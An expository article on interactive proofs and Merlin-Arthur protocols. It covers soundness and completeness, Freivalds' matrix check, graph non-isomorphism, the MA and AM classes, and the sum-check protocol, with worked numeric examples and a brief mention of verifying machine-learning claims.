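# Interactive proofs and Merlin-Arthur protocols: verifying computations and claims about machine learning

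## What is an interactive proof, and what do completeness and soundness promise?

In an interactive proof, a weak computer checks a claim from a powerful computer it does not trust. The weak computer exchanges messages with the powerful one, choosing some of its questions at random, and then accepts or rejects the claim. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and *Trading Group Theory for Randomness*, by László Babai, introduced the idea independently at the same conference in 1985. It became central to complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time, memory and other resources needed to solve them. Engineers later used it to build systems that let customers check a cloud provider's work, and researchers have since applied it to claims about machine learning, such as the claim that a particular neural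 network produced a particular output.

The powerful party is called the prover and the weak one the verifier. Babai called them Merlin and Arthur, and both pairs of names are still used. Merlin may have unlimited computing power, and he wants Arthur to accept whether or not the claim is true. Arthur has to finish in polynomial time, which means that his number of steps may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, illustrates the roles with a business that stores its data with a cloud provider and asks the provider to run a program f on the data. The provider then claims that f(data) = y. The claim may be false because the provider lost some data, because a machine failed or because the provider is cheating, and Arthur doesn't need to know which. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art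 Report*, point out that verified computation establishes that the prover executed f correctly, not that f was the right program to run, so a bug in f goes undetected.

### Written proofs and where they run out

Take a map of 20 towns and the claim that some route along its roads visits every town exactly once (a Hamiltonian path). Merlin writes down the route. Arthur checks that it contains all 20 towns, that no town occurs twice and that a road joins each town to the next. He is done after a few dozen steps, however long Merlin had to search. NP is the class of all yes-or-no questions that work like this: whenever the answer is yes, there is a short proof that a verifier without any coins can check in polynomial time. With x for the claim, π for the proof and V for the verifier's procedure, where the output 1 means "accept":

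- if x is true, V(x, π) = 1 for some π;
- if x is false, V(x, π) = 0 for every π.

Neither line allows any exception, which is why Woodcock and colleagues speak of perfect completeness and perfect soundness.

Now suppose Merlin claims that the map has no such route. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Wang, 2025) uses this case to show the limits of written proofs. No known kind of short certificate works for every map without a route, and there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders to check for just 20 towns. Goldwasser and colleagues loosened the notion of proof by allowing the recipient a very small probability of being wrong and requiring him to "actively ask questions" instead of only reading a written proof.

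### The two conditions

Let P be the honest prover, who follows the protocol, and let P* be any prover at all. A protocol is an interactive proof for a set of claims if it meets two conditions:

- Completeness: if x is true, Pr[V accepts x after talking to P] ≥ 2/3.
- Soundness: if x is false, Pr[V accepts x after talking to P*] ≤ 1/3, for every P*.

The probabilities are only over Arthur's coin tosses. The claim x is not random, so the bounds hold for every input, including the hardest. Completeness concerns a single prover who cooperates, while soundness covers every possible strategy, including those nobody has thought of and those that would take too long to carry out in practice. Thaler notes that a cheating Merlin gains nothing by tossing coins of his own, because if a random strategy succeeds with probability p, then at least one fixed setting of its coins succeeds with probability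 at least p.

Completeness applies only when Merlin follows the protocol, so a rejection does not show that the claim is false. Merlin may have been lazy or faulty. Soundness limits the probability that Arthur accepts a false claim to 1/3, but the share of accepted claims that are false can be higher. If Merlin submits only false claims, for example, every claim Arthur accepts is false.

The error bound of one third is a convention. It is too high for practical use, but Arthur can reduce it by repeating the protocol with fresh coins. In many protocols, including all the interactive proofs in Thaler's survey, the honest Merlin always succeeds, so Arthur can accept the claim only if every run ends in acceptance. He then accepts a false claim after k runs with probability at most (1/3)ᵏ. That is 1 in 59,049 after 10 runs, less than one in a million after 13, and less than 2⁻¹²⁸, a level that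 cryptographers aim for, after 81. Merlin may change his strategy between runs, but because the coins are fresh, the bound of 1/3 applies to each run regardless of what happened in earlier ones.

If the honest Merlin sometimes fails too, Arthur has to go by the majority of the runs, and the error falls more slowly. Three runs reduce it from 33% to 26%, and eleven runs to 12%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error after k runs is at most e^(−k/18), so 251 runs are enough to bring it below one in a million.

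### A worked example: checking a matrix product

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check in 1977 that is older than the definition and already has most of its parts. Multiplying two square tables of numbers (matrices) with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. Merlin hands over a table C and claims that it is the product AB:

```
A =  1  2     B =  5  6     AB =  19  22     C =  19  22
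     3  4          7  8           43  50          43  51
```

The last entry should be 50, but Merlin wrote 51. Arthur does not know AB. He tosses a coin to choose 0 or 1 for each of the two entries in a column x, which gives four possible columns, and then compares Cx with A(Bx). He computes Bx first and then multiplies A by the resulting column, so he never multiplies one table by another.

| x | Cx | A(Bx) | Arthur's decision |
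|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 51) | (22, 50) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 94) | (41, 93) | reject |

A true C passes for every x. This false C passes half the time, and no false C of any size passes more often. To see why, let D = C − AB, and suppose that D has a nonzero entry d in row i and column j. Row i of Dx equals d·xⱼ plus terms that do not involve xⱼ. Once Arthur has tossed all the other coins, the sum of those terms is fixed, so at most one of the two possible values of xⱼ makes row i of Dx zero. The error per run is therefore at most 1/2, and after twenty independent runs it is below one in a million.

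Arthur can make one run as reliable as many by drawing from a larger set of random numbers. In the version that Thaler analyses, all arithmetic is modulo a prime p, which means keeping only remainders after division by p. Arthur draws one number r between 0 and p − 1 and uses the column x = (1, r, r², …, rⁿ⁻¹). Each entry of Dx is then a polynomial in r of degree at most n − 1. A nonzero polynomial of that degree has at most n − 1 roots, so a false C passes with probability at most (n − 1)/p. For the tables above and p = 101, Dx = (0, r), so the false C passes only if r = 0, which has probability 1/101. If r = 7, for example, Arthur finds that Cx = (72, 97) and A(Bx) = (72, 90), and rejects C.

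Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and columns by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. One run of the check multiplies a table by a column three times, which takes about three million steps, so twenty runs take about 60 million. For tables with n rows and columns, the check takes time proportional to n², about as long as reading the three tables. The fastest known multiplication methods take time proportional to roughly n^2.37 and are too complicated to be practical.

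### Why the coins have to come late

The check depends on Merlin handing over C before Arthur draws x. If Arthur always used x = (1, 1), he would only compare the totals of the rows, and Merlin could send a table with the rows 20, 21 and 43, 50. Two entries are wrong, but both rows have the right totals (41 and 93), so Arthur would accept every time.

Without coins, Arthur can't verify claims outside NP, however many questions he asks. His questions follow by a fixed rule from the input and the earlier messages, so Merlin can work out the whole conversation in advance and send it as one message. Arthur then checks that the questions are the ones he would have asked and that he would have accepted at the end. The message is therefore a written proof of the kind NP allows. The same is true if Arthur has coins but requires a soundness error of exactly zero. No sequence of tosses can then lead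 him to accept a false claim, so Merlin can choose the tosses himself.

Letting Arthur flip coins but not ask questions also seems to add little. Most researchers expect MA, the class of claims that Arthur can check using coin flips after a single message from Merlin, to equal NP. Freivalds' check is of this kind, and its coin flips make checking faster. Coins and questions together extend what Arthur can check much further, to every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

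### Hidden coins and open ones

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff gave a protocol that uses both ingredients and also depends on secrecy. A number a is a quadratic residue modulo n if some square leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Modulo 7, the squares of 1 to 6 leave the remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1, so 1, 2 and 4 are residues and 3, 5 and 6 are not. Listing the residues is easy for a small modulus, but deciding whether a number is a residue is thought to be hard when n is large and Arthur does not know its prime factors.

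Merlin claims that a is a non-residue. In Wang's account, Arthur picks a random number r and secretly tosses a coin. He sends the remainder of r² on heads and the remainder of a·r² on tails, and Merlin must say how the coin landed. Modulo 7, if a = 3 and r = 2, Arthur sends 4 or 5, and a Merlin who can tell residues from non-residues always answers correctly. If a = 2, the claim is false. Heads then produces 1, 2 and 4 equally often, and so does tails, because doubling 1, 2 and 4 modulo 7 gives 2, 4 and 1. The number Merlin receives therefore gives him no information about the coin. Even with unlimited computing power he can only guess, so he answers correctly in all m rounds with probability 1/2ᵐ.

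These are private coins, whereas in a public-coin protocol Merlin sees each toss as soon as Arthur makes it, but not before. Keeping the coins private adds very little power. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that any set of claims with a private-coin protocol also has a public-coin protocol. The two protocols differ, since revealing the coins in the residue protocol would give Merlin the answers. The public-coin version has slightly more rounds and gives the verifier polynomially more work.

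The two founding papers treat the verifier's random coins differently because they were written for different purposes. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff studied how much knowledge a proof reveals beyond the truth of the claim, a question with uses in cryptography, and they allowed the verifier to keep its coins secret. Babai was working on problems about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetries. He wanted to place those problems in a randomised version of NP that lies only just above NP, and public coins were enough for that.

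### Proofs and arguments

An argument is like an interactive proof, except that its soundness has to hold only against provers that run in polynomial time. Messages that would convince the verifier of a false claim may well exist, but finding them would take more computation than any realistic prover can manage, typically because the prover would have to break a cryptosystem. Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau introduced the notion in 1986.

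A variant of Freivalds' check shows the difference. Suppose Arthur and Merlin cannot talk to each other, so Merlin computes r himself by applying a public hash function, which scrambles its input into random-looking output, to the three tables. Merlin can now try different false C's until he finds one whose r lets it pass. For tables of the size above, this takes about a hundred attempts when p = 101 and about 2¹²⁸ when p is near 2¹²⁸. With the larger p, false tables that pass still exist, but nobody is going to find one.

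In exchange, Arthur can use Merlin's message to convince others. Thaler points out that the record of an interactive proof convinces only the person who tossed the coins, since a third party cannot tell whether Merlin knew the questions beforehand. In the hashed version, anyone can recompute r and repeat the check.

### Four strengths of soundness

People also use "soundness" for weaker guarantees, particularly when a trained model is the prover or the verifier. To compare these versions, let s(x, P*) be the probability that Arthur accepts the false claim x from the prover P*, and let ε be the error we are willing to tolerate.

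- Worst-case soundness: s(x, P*) ≤ ε for every false x and every P*. This is the condition in the definition of an interactive proof, which Thaler also calls statistical soundness.
- Computational soundness: s(x, P*) ≤ ε for every false x and every P* that runs in polynomial time. It usually rests on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard.
- Average-case soundness: the average of s(x, P*) is at most ε when x comes from a stated distribution of false claims. Individual claims may do much worse.
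- Measured soundness: someone trains one particular adversary to deceive Arthur and estimates how often it succeeds on a sample of test cases.

Worst-case soundness implies the other three, but they imply very little about worst-case soundness, as the Arthur who only compares row totals shows. If false tables come from random faults that each change a single entry, every fault changes a row total, so his average error is zero. His measured error is also zero against an adversary that has learned to alter one entry at a time, because that adversary always fails. But his worst-case error is 1, because he always accepts the table with 20 and 21 in its top row.

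Repetition may not help with an average-case error either, since it reduces only the part of the error that comes from Arthur's coins. If the average error is 1%, Arthur might accept each false claim with probability 1%, in which case more runs help. But he might instead always accept one false claim in a hundred. More runs then change nothing, and a Merlin who can choose his claims will choose one that Arthur always accepts. By Markov's inequality, the 1% average guarantees only that at most a tenth of the false claims have an error of 10% or more, which is little protection against a Merlin who knows which ones they are.

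A trained adversary's success rate is a lower bound on the worst-case error, because another prover may succeed more often. If the adversary fails in all of 1,000 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its success rate on such cases is below about 0.3%. The 0.3% bound does not apply to an adversary trained differently.

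## What can Arthur check with one or two messages?

The shortest protocols with coins have one or two messages. The class MA consists of the claims Arthur can check by receiving a message from Merlin and then tossing his coins. For the class AM, Arthur tosses first and shows Merlin the result before Merlin replies. Babai and Moran (1988) worked out much of the theory of both classes, requiring worst-case soundness throughout.

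### The order of the moves

Let r be Arthur's coin tosses, w Merlin's message and V the final check, which runs in polynomial time and uses no coins beyond r. A set of claims is in MA if

- for every true x, some w satisfies Pr_r[V(x, w, r) = 1] ≥ 2/3;
- for every false x, every w satisfies Pr_r[V(x, w, r) = 1] ≤ 1/3.

It is in AM if

- for every true x, Pr_r[some w satisfies V(x, w, r) = 1] ≥ 2/3;
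- for every false x, Pr_r[some w satisfies V(x, w, r) = 1] ≤ 1/3.

In AM Merlin sees Arthur's coin tosses before he sends his message, so he can choose a different one for each toss, whereas in MA a single message has to work for most tosses. His best chance of winning is max_w avg_r V in MA and avg_r max_w V in AM. The AM value is never smaller, because Merlin can always ignore the tosses. Seeing them can help him convince Arthur of false claims as well as true ones.

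In Freivalds' check of a matrix product, for every column x there is some false table C that passes, so a Merlin who sees x before he writes C can always cheat. Arthur can prevent this by drawing many columns at once. Suppose the tables have two rows and two columns and all arithmetic is modulo 101. There are 101⁴ possible tables C, which is fewer than 2²⁸. If Arthur draws 30 columns, any particular false C passes all 30 tests with probability at most 2⁻³⁰, so the probability that any false C passes is below 2²⁸ × 2⁻³⁰ = 1/4. Merlin may now see all the columns in advance, because usually no false table passes. The same argument works for every MA protocol if Arthur repeats his check until the error for one message is well below 1 divided by the number of possible messages, so MA is contained in AM.

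### Why perfect completeness costs nothing

In both definitions an honest Merlin may fail a third of the time, but Arthur can reduce this to zero without changing either class. For MA, suppose Arthur tosses 1,000 coins and errs with probability at most 2⁻²⁰ in either direction. Besides his usual message w, Merlin now sends 51 strings of 1,000 bits, called shifts. Arthur tosses his coins to get r. For each shift, he makes a copy of r with the bits flipped wherever the shift has a 1. He accepts if his original check accepts w with at least one of the 51 resulting strings.

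If the claim is true and Merlin picks the shifts at random, the probability that a given r fails with all 51 shifts is at most 2⁻¹⁰²⁰. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values of r, so the probability that at least one of them fails with all 51 is at most 2⁻²⁰. So some set of shifts works for every r, and an honest Merlin with enough computing power can send one. If the claim is false, each shifted string is uniformly random, so Arthur accepts with probability at most 51 × 2⁻²⁰, or about one in 20,000. Wu sketches this argument in *Interactive proofs and Merlin-Arthur games*. It goes back to work on BPP, the class of problems Arthur can solve on his own using coin flips, with a small probability of error.

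In *Another proof that BPP ⊆ PH (and more)*, Goldreich and Zuckerman give a different proof, in which Merlin chooses the first half of Arthur's coin flips. They first reduce errors so that fewer than 2^(m/3) of the 2^m possible strings of coin flips mislead Arthur. There are 2^(m/2) possible first halves, more than the number of misleading strings, so for a true claim Merlin can choose one that begins no misleading string. For a false claim, the choice helps him little, because fewer than 2^(m/3) of the 2^(m/2) ways to complete any first half mislead Arthur. AM also keeps its power under perfect completeness. In *6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory*, Sudan and Glasser (2007) credit Goldwasser and Sipser with a still more general conversion, from private coins with errors on both true and false claims to public coins with errors only on false claims.

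Perfect completeness makes it easy to place the two classes. A claim in MA is now true exactly when there is a w such that V accepts for every r, and a claim in AM exactly when for every r there is a w such that V accepts. These are the two forms of statement that define the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes that begins with NP:

| Class | Form of a true claim | Who acts |
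|---|---|---|
| NP | there is a w | Merlin alone |
| BPP | most r | Arthur alone |
| MA | there is a w that works for most r | Merlin, then Arthur |
| AM | for most r there is a w | Arthur, then Merlin |
| Σ₂ | there is a w that works for every r | – |
| Π₂ | for every r there is a w | – |

"Some ten roads can be closed so that no route through all the towns remains" is a claim of the Σ₂ form, where w is the set of ten roads and r is a route. MA contains NP, because Arthur can check a proof without using randomness, and BPP, because he can ignore Merlin. MA lies in Σ₂, and it also lies in Π₂ because it is contained in AM, which lies in Π₂. Goldreich and Zuckerman give a tighter bound on MA. They show that a randomised algorithm that can query an NP solver can decide every MA problem without ever giving a wrong answer, though it occasionally gives none. Nobody has proved that any of these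 classes differ, because P = NP is still possible and would make them all equal.

### Telling two graphs apart

A graph consists of points (vertices) and lines (edges) that join some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one produces the other. Merlin can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by writing down the renaming, so graph isomorphism is in NP. Nobody knows a general way to write a polynomial-length proof that two graphs are not isomorphic. The best known general method is to run Babai's 2015 isomorphism algorithm, whose running time grows somewhat faster than any polynomial.

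Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a protocol with private coins:

1. Arthur secretly picks G₁ or G₂ with a coin toss, renames its vertices at random and sends the resulting graph H.
2. Merlin says which of the two graphs Arthur started from.
3. Arthur accepts if Merlin is right.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, H is isomorphic to only one of them, and Merlin can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, a random renaming of G₁ has the same distribution as a random renaming of G₂, so H carries no information about the coin and Merlin is right half the time. Arthur can send 20 shuffled graphs in one message, so he accepts a false claim with probability below one in a million.

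Merlin only needs to be able to solve graph isomorphism here, so a program can play his role. Arora and Barak (2007) describe in *Computational Complexity* how Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan used this to check software. Suppose an untrusted program reports that G₁ and G₂ are not isomorphic. Arthur picks one of them at random, shuffles it, and runs the program to test whether the result is isomorphic to G₁. The right answer is yes if he shuffled G₁ and no if he shuffled G₂. If the report was false, the program has only a 50% chance of passing each test. Passing many such tests is strong evidence that the program's answer for this pair is correct, but Arthur learns nothing about its answers for other graphs.

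### The same claim with open coins

Here, as in the residue protocol, Merlin would know the answer if he could see Arthur's coin flip. Goldwasser and Sipser avoided this problem by restating the claim as one about the size of a set.

Take all graphs on the vertices 1 to n that are isomorphic to G₁ or G₂. There are n! ways to rename the vertices, so if every renaming gives a new graph, the set has n! members when G₁ and G₂ are isomorphic and 2·n! when they are not. Symmetric graphs break this count, because some renamings leave them unchanged. To correct for it, let S contain pairs (H, π), where H is one of these graphs and π is a renaming that leaves H unchanged (an automorphism, with "rename nothing" included). For a path and a star, each with four vertices and three edges, the numbers are:

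| Graph | Copies on vertices 1 to 4 | Automorphisms of each copy | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Star | 4 | 6 | 24 |

Each graph now contributes 4! = 24 pairs. S has 48 members when G₁ and G₂ are a path and a star, but only 24 when both are paths. Merlin can prove that a pair is in S by sending a renaming that turns G₁ or G₂ into H, and Arthur can check for himself that π leaves H unchanged.

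It remains for Merlin to show that S has at least s = 2·n! members and not just s/2. For large n, S is far too big to list, so Arthur samples it with a hash function:

1. Arthur takes M bins, where M is a power of two between 2s and 4s. He draws a random function h that puts every possible pair into one of the bins, draws a random bin y, and sends both h and y to Merlin.
2. Merlin looks for a member z of S with h(z) = y, and sends it with the proof that z is in S.
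3. Arthur accepts if the proof is correct and h(z) = y.

A completely random h would be too long to send because it would need an entry for every possible pair. Arthur instead treats z as an element of a finite field, a number system in which one can divide by anything except zero. He draws two random elements a and b and uses some of the digits of az + b as the bin number. For two different inputs z and z′ and any outputs u and u′, exactly one choice of a and b gives az + b = u and az′ + b = u′. Any two members of S therefore fall into bins independently of each other, and the argument needs only this pairwise independence.

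Suppose first that S has at most s/2 members. They fill at most s/2 of the M bins, so the random bin y contains a member of S with probability at most s/(2M). Now suppose that S has at least s members, and consider s of them. Each lands in bin y with probability 1/M, and these probabilities add up to s/M. The sum counts some outcomes more than once, namely those in which several members land in y. There are fewer than s²/2 pairs of members, and both members of a given pair land in y with probability 1/M², so subtracting s²/(2M²) is enough to correct for this. With p = s/M, which lies between 1/4 and 1/2,

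- if S is small, Pr[Merlin can answer] ≤ p/2;
- if S is large, Pr[Merlin can answer] ≥ p − p²/2 ≥ 3p/4.

For the path and the star, s = 48 and M = 128. Merlin can answer at least 30.6% of the time, whereas for two paths he could answer at most 18.75% of the time. Arthur learns little from one run, so he sends many independent pairs h and y in one message and counts the correct answers. If he makes 2,200 runs and accepts when Merlin answers at least a quarter of them, both error probabilities are below one in a million by Hoeffding's inequality. The number of runs does not have to grow with the graphs, because the gap between 3p/4 and p/2 does not shrink.

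A cheating Merlin fails in the private-coin protocol because he does not know Arthur's coin. In the public-coin protocol he sees every coin, but he still fails because the bin is usually empty. With public coins, however, Arthur needs 2,200 runs instead of 20, and he loses perfect completeness unless he adds a step to restore it. Merlin also has to find a member of S that lands in a particular bin, which, as Arora and Barak point out, seems harder than telling two graphs apart.

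Babai and Moran reach the same result by counting symmetries. If two connected graphs have a and b automorphisms, the graph made by placing them side by side has 2ab automorphisms if they are isomorphic, because the halves can also swap places, and ab if they are not. Two paths of equal length have 2 · 2 · 2 = 8, and a path and a three-leaf star have 2 · 6 = 12. Merlin again uses hashing to establish the factor of two.

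### Opening the coins and merging the rounds

S is closely related to the messages Arthur might send in the private-coin protocol. Each possible message can result from either outcome of his coin flip if the graphs are isomorphic, but from only one if they are not, so non-isomorphic graphs give twice as many possible messages. Goldwasser and Sipser's general theorem extends this idea to replace private coins with public ones, using at most two extra messages.

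Suppose that in a two-message protocol Arthur computes a question z from ℓ private coins and Merlin replies with y. After enough repetition, either almost all of the 2^ℓ coin sequences lead Arthur to accept or only a tiny fraction do, so Merlin has to show that the accepting set is large. In the version presented in *Interactive Proofs and Arthur-Merlin Games* (Beame and Ré, 2004), he groups the accepting sequences by question. If Arthur instead asked him for accepting coins in a random bin, Merlin would know the coins before choosing y, whereas in the original protocol he knows only z. Merlin sorts the questions into about ℓ classes, where questions in the same class have the same number of accepting sequences to within a factor of two, and picks the class that covers the most sequences. He then uses hashing to show that the class contains many questions and that a question from it has many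 accepting sequences. Multiplying the two bounds gives a lower bound on the size of the whole accepting set. Picking one class loses a factor of about ℓ, which is small compared with the exponential gap created by repetition.

Babai and Moran show that for any constant k ≥ 2, public-coin protocols with k messages can prove exactly the claims in AM. The main step swaps Merlin's first message with Arthur's coins. Suppose that in the original protocol Merlin sends u, Arthur sends coins r and Merlin sends v, and that a false claim succeeds with probability at most 1/20. In the new protocol, Arthur first sends m independent coin sequences r₁, …, r_m. Merlin replies with a single u for all the sequences and a separate vᵢ for each. Arthur accepts if the original protocol would accept (u, rᵢ, vᵢ) for most i.

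If the claim is false, then for a fixed u, Merlin wins at least half of the m games with probability at most 2^m × (1/20)^(m/2), which is below 2⁻ᵐ. If u has q bits, Merlin has 2^q choices, so with m = q + 2 games, the probability that any choice lets him win at least half is below 1/4. If the claim is true, he can send the u he would have sent anyway. The same argument showed that MA is contained in AM, but here there is one more message at the end.

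Each swap multiplies the length of the conversation by a factor that depends on q. The length stays polynomial after a constant number of swaps, but if the number of rounds grows with the input, repeated swaps make the conversation exponentially long. Babai and Moran avoid part of this growth by letting Arthur pick one of the m games at random and continue only that one. Even when the number of messages grows with the input, they can then halve it any constant number of times, but they cannot reduce it to two this way.

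### What two messages probably cannot prove

The class coNP contains the claims whose falsehood has a short written proof. One example is "This map has no route through every town", because such a route would disprove it. Graph non-isomorphism is another, and it is also in AM. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos proved that if all of coNP were in AM, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

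Babai and Moran derive this from the merging of rounds in a few lines. Suppose Merlin wants to prove that there are ten roads whose closure leaves no route through all the towns. He first names the ten roads. The claim that the remaining map has no such route is in coNP, so by assumption he can prove it with an AM protocol. Merging reduces the three messages (Merlin, Arthur, Merlin) to two, so the original claim is in AM and hence in Π₂. The same reasoning applies to every claim in Σ₂, so Σ₂ = Π₂ and all higher levels of the hierarchy collapse to the second. Most complexity theorists think this collapse does not happen, although nobody can rule it out.

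Graph isomorphism is therefore unlikely to be NP-complete, or as hard as any problem in NP. If it were, every coNP claim would translate into a claim that two graphs are not isomorphic, and coNP would lie in AM. Cryptographers face the same obstacle when they try to prove encryption secure assuming only that NP-complete problems are hard. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Holenstein and Künzler, 2018) reviews several results of this kind, including one by Andrej Bogdanov and Chin Ho Lee on homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. For a broad range of such schemes, a security proof based on an NP-complete problem would collapse the hierarchy to the second level.

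Very short answers are also unlikely to suffice for NP-complete problems, although Merlin sends only 20 bits in total in the private-coin graph protocol, however large the graphs are. *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* (Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2002) shows that if Merlin can prove a set of claims by sending b bits, then the opposite claims have a constant-round proof that takes time exponential in b but not in anything else. If b grows only like the logarithm of the input length, that time is polynomial. So if Merlin could prove with so few bits that a route through every town exists, coNP would be inside AM.

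### Doing without the coins

Babai and Moran suggest that mankind could agree on one random string, perhaps from a Geiger counter, and use it as Arthur's opening move in AM protocols. Merlin's reply would then be worth recording, because later generations could check it against the same string. However, Merlin could look at the string and pick a false claim for which it fails. Repetition also removes this danger, because it can bring the error for each of the 2ⁿ claims of n bits below 2^(−n−1), and then more than half of all strings give the right result for every claim. Arthur therefore needs no fresh coins once he has a good string for each input length, but nobody knows how to compute one and be certain that it is good.

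A pseudorandom generator would solve this. It stretches a short seed into a long string that looks random to a given kind of test. If the seed has c·log₂ n bits, there are only n^c seeds, and Merlin can answer the challenges from all of them in a single message. Arthur checks every answer and accepts if most of them pass. He tosses no coins, so the message is an ordinary NP proof.

Researchers can build such generators if certain problems are hard enough. For MA, the generator only has to fool Arthur's check, so it is enough that some problem solvable in time 2^(O(n)) needs circuits of size 2^(δn) for some constant δ > 0. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson derived P = BPP from this assumption in 1997. For AM, the generator has to preserve the probability that Merlin has an answer, which is harder to test, so the problem must stay hard even for nondeterministic circuits, which receive a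 proof string as help. Adam Klivans and Dieter van Melkebeek obtained AM = NP from an assumption of this type in 1999, and Peter Bro Miltersen and N. V. Vinodchandran weakened the assumption in the same year. Many complexity theorists find these assumptions plausible, but a proof of any of them seems far off.

If they are true, coins don't let Arthur check any more claims in a constant number of rounds than he could without them, and any two non-isomorphic graphs have a short written proof that they are not isomorphic. Coins would still save work, because without them Merlin would have to answer n^c challenges, whereas a few coins reduce this to a constant number. Coins can also save much time on problems that Arthur could solve alone, as with Freivalds' check. Williams (2016), in *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur*, gives a one-message example for arithmetic circuits, which compute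 polynomials by additions and multiplications. Arthur would ordinarily need about K·s steps to evaluate a circuit with s operations at K points. If Merlin sends the values and a proof, Arthur needs about K·(n + d) + s, where n is the number of inputs and d the degree of the polynomial. For a million operations, a million points and n = d = 100, that is roughly 200 million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring logarithmic factors.

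## What does a longer conversation add?

Arthur seems able to check far more when the number of rounds grows with the length of the claim than when it is constant. At a conference in 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan presented a protocol in which Merlin proves how many solutions a logical formula has. Adi Shamir extended it at the same conference to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Both protocols use public coins and begin by turning a formula into a polynomial.

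### Formulas as polynomials

A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". Arithmetisation writes 1 for true and 0 for false, and then replaces

- "not x" by 1 − x;
- "x and y" by xy;
- "x or y" by x + y − xy.

The resulting polynomial equals 1 at every 0/1 input that satisfies the formula and 0 at every other 0/1 input. For example, the formula "(x or y) and (not x or z)" becomes

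g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x + xz).

Four of the eight possible inputs satisfy the formula: (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), so g sums to 4 over all eight inputs. For a formula with n variables, the number of solutions is a sum of 2ⁿ terms, and the formula has no solution exactly when that sum is 0. Every coNP claim can be translated into a claim that such a sum is 0, including the claim that a map has no route through every town.

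The polynomial also has values at inputs other than 0 and 1, which have no logical meaning. Modulo 101, g(5, 7, 10) = 53. Arthur needs these extra inputs because two formulas may differ at a single 0/1 input, and a random 0/1 test would then find the difference with probability only 1/2ⁿ. For example, subtracting xyz from g gives a polynomial for a formula that (1, 1, 1) no longer satisfies, but leaves the values at the other seven 0/1 inputs unchanged. Modulo 101, xyz is nonzero unless x, y or z is 0. If Arthur draws all three numbers at random from 0 to 100, the two polynomials differ at that point with probability (100/101)³, or about 97%.

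The same is true of any two different polynomials of low degree. Two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most d, agree at no more than d points, for the same reason as in Freivalds' check. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials in several variables, of total degree at most d, agree on at most a fraction d/|F| of all points, where F is the field (here the remainders modulo p) and |F| is its number of elements. This bound is useful only if d is much smaller than |F|. Arithmetisation keeps d small because the total degree is at most the number of times variables occur in the formula.

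### The sum-check protocol

Let g be a polynomial in n variables with degree at most d in each, and let v₀ be the value that Merlin claims for its sum over all 0/1 inputs. Arthur could evaluate g at any one point, but 2ⁿ points are too many. The sum-check protocol removes one variable per round. In round i:

1. Merlin sends a polynomial qᵢ(X) in one variable. The honest choice is the sum of g(r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁, X, bᵢ₊₁, …, bₙ) over all 0/1 values of the b's.
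2. Arthur checks that qᵢ has degree at most d and that qᵢ(0) + qᵢ(1) = vᵢ₋₁. If either check fails, he rejects.
3. Arthur draws a random rᵢ from the field, sends it to Merlin and sets vᵢ = qᵢ(rᵢ).

After the last round, Arthur computes g(r₁, …, rₙ) himself and accepts if it equals vₙ.

Suppose that Merlin honestly claims 4 for the formula above, with arithmetic modulo 101. In the first round he adds up g(X, y, z) over the four 0/1 choices of y and z, which gives (X + 1)(2 − X) = 2 + X − X². If Arthur draws 5, 7 and 10, the conversation is:

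| Round | Merlin's polynomial | Values at 0 and 1 | Sum | Arthur's r | Value at r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + X − X² | 2, 2 | 4 | 5 | 83 |
| 2 | 86 + 12Y | 86, 98 | 83 | 7 | 69 |
| 3 | 92 + 87Z | 92, 78 | 69 | 10 | 53 |

Each sum matches the value at the end of the previous row, and Arthur's own calculation, g(5, 7, 10) = 53, matches the last value, so he accepts.

Now suppose that Merlin claims 5 solutions. The true first polynomial would expose him at once, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. He has to send a different one, for example 2 + 2X − X²:

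| Round | Merlin's polynomial | Values at 0 and 1 | Sum | Arthur's r | Value at r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 2X − X² | 2, 3 | 5 | 5 | 88 |
| 2 | 86 + 17Y | 86, 2 | 88 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 92 + 21Z | 92, 12 | 3 | 10 | 100 |

Every sum still matches, but Merlin must defend 88 in the second round, when the true value is 83, and 3 in the third, when the true value is 69. At the end Arthur computes 53, compares it with 100 and rejects.

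This Merlin escapes detection only if Arthur draws a 0 in some round, because each false polynomial agrees with the true one only at 0. After such a draw the remaining claim is true, and Merlin can finish honestly. This happens with probability about 3%. A cleverer Merlin could choose a false first polynomial that agrees with the true one at two points, but no more, because its degree is at most 2. In the second and third rounds the degree is at most 1, so a false polynomial can agree with the true one at only one point. No strategy therefore succeeds with probability above (2 + 1 + 1)/101, or about 4%.

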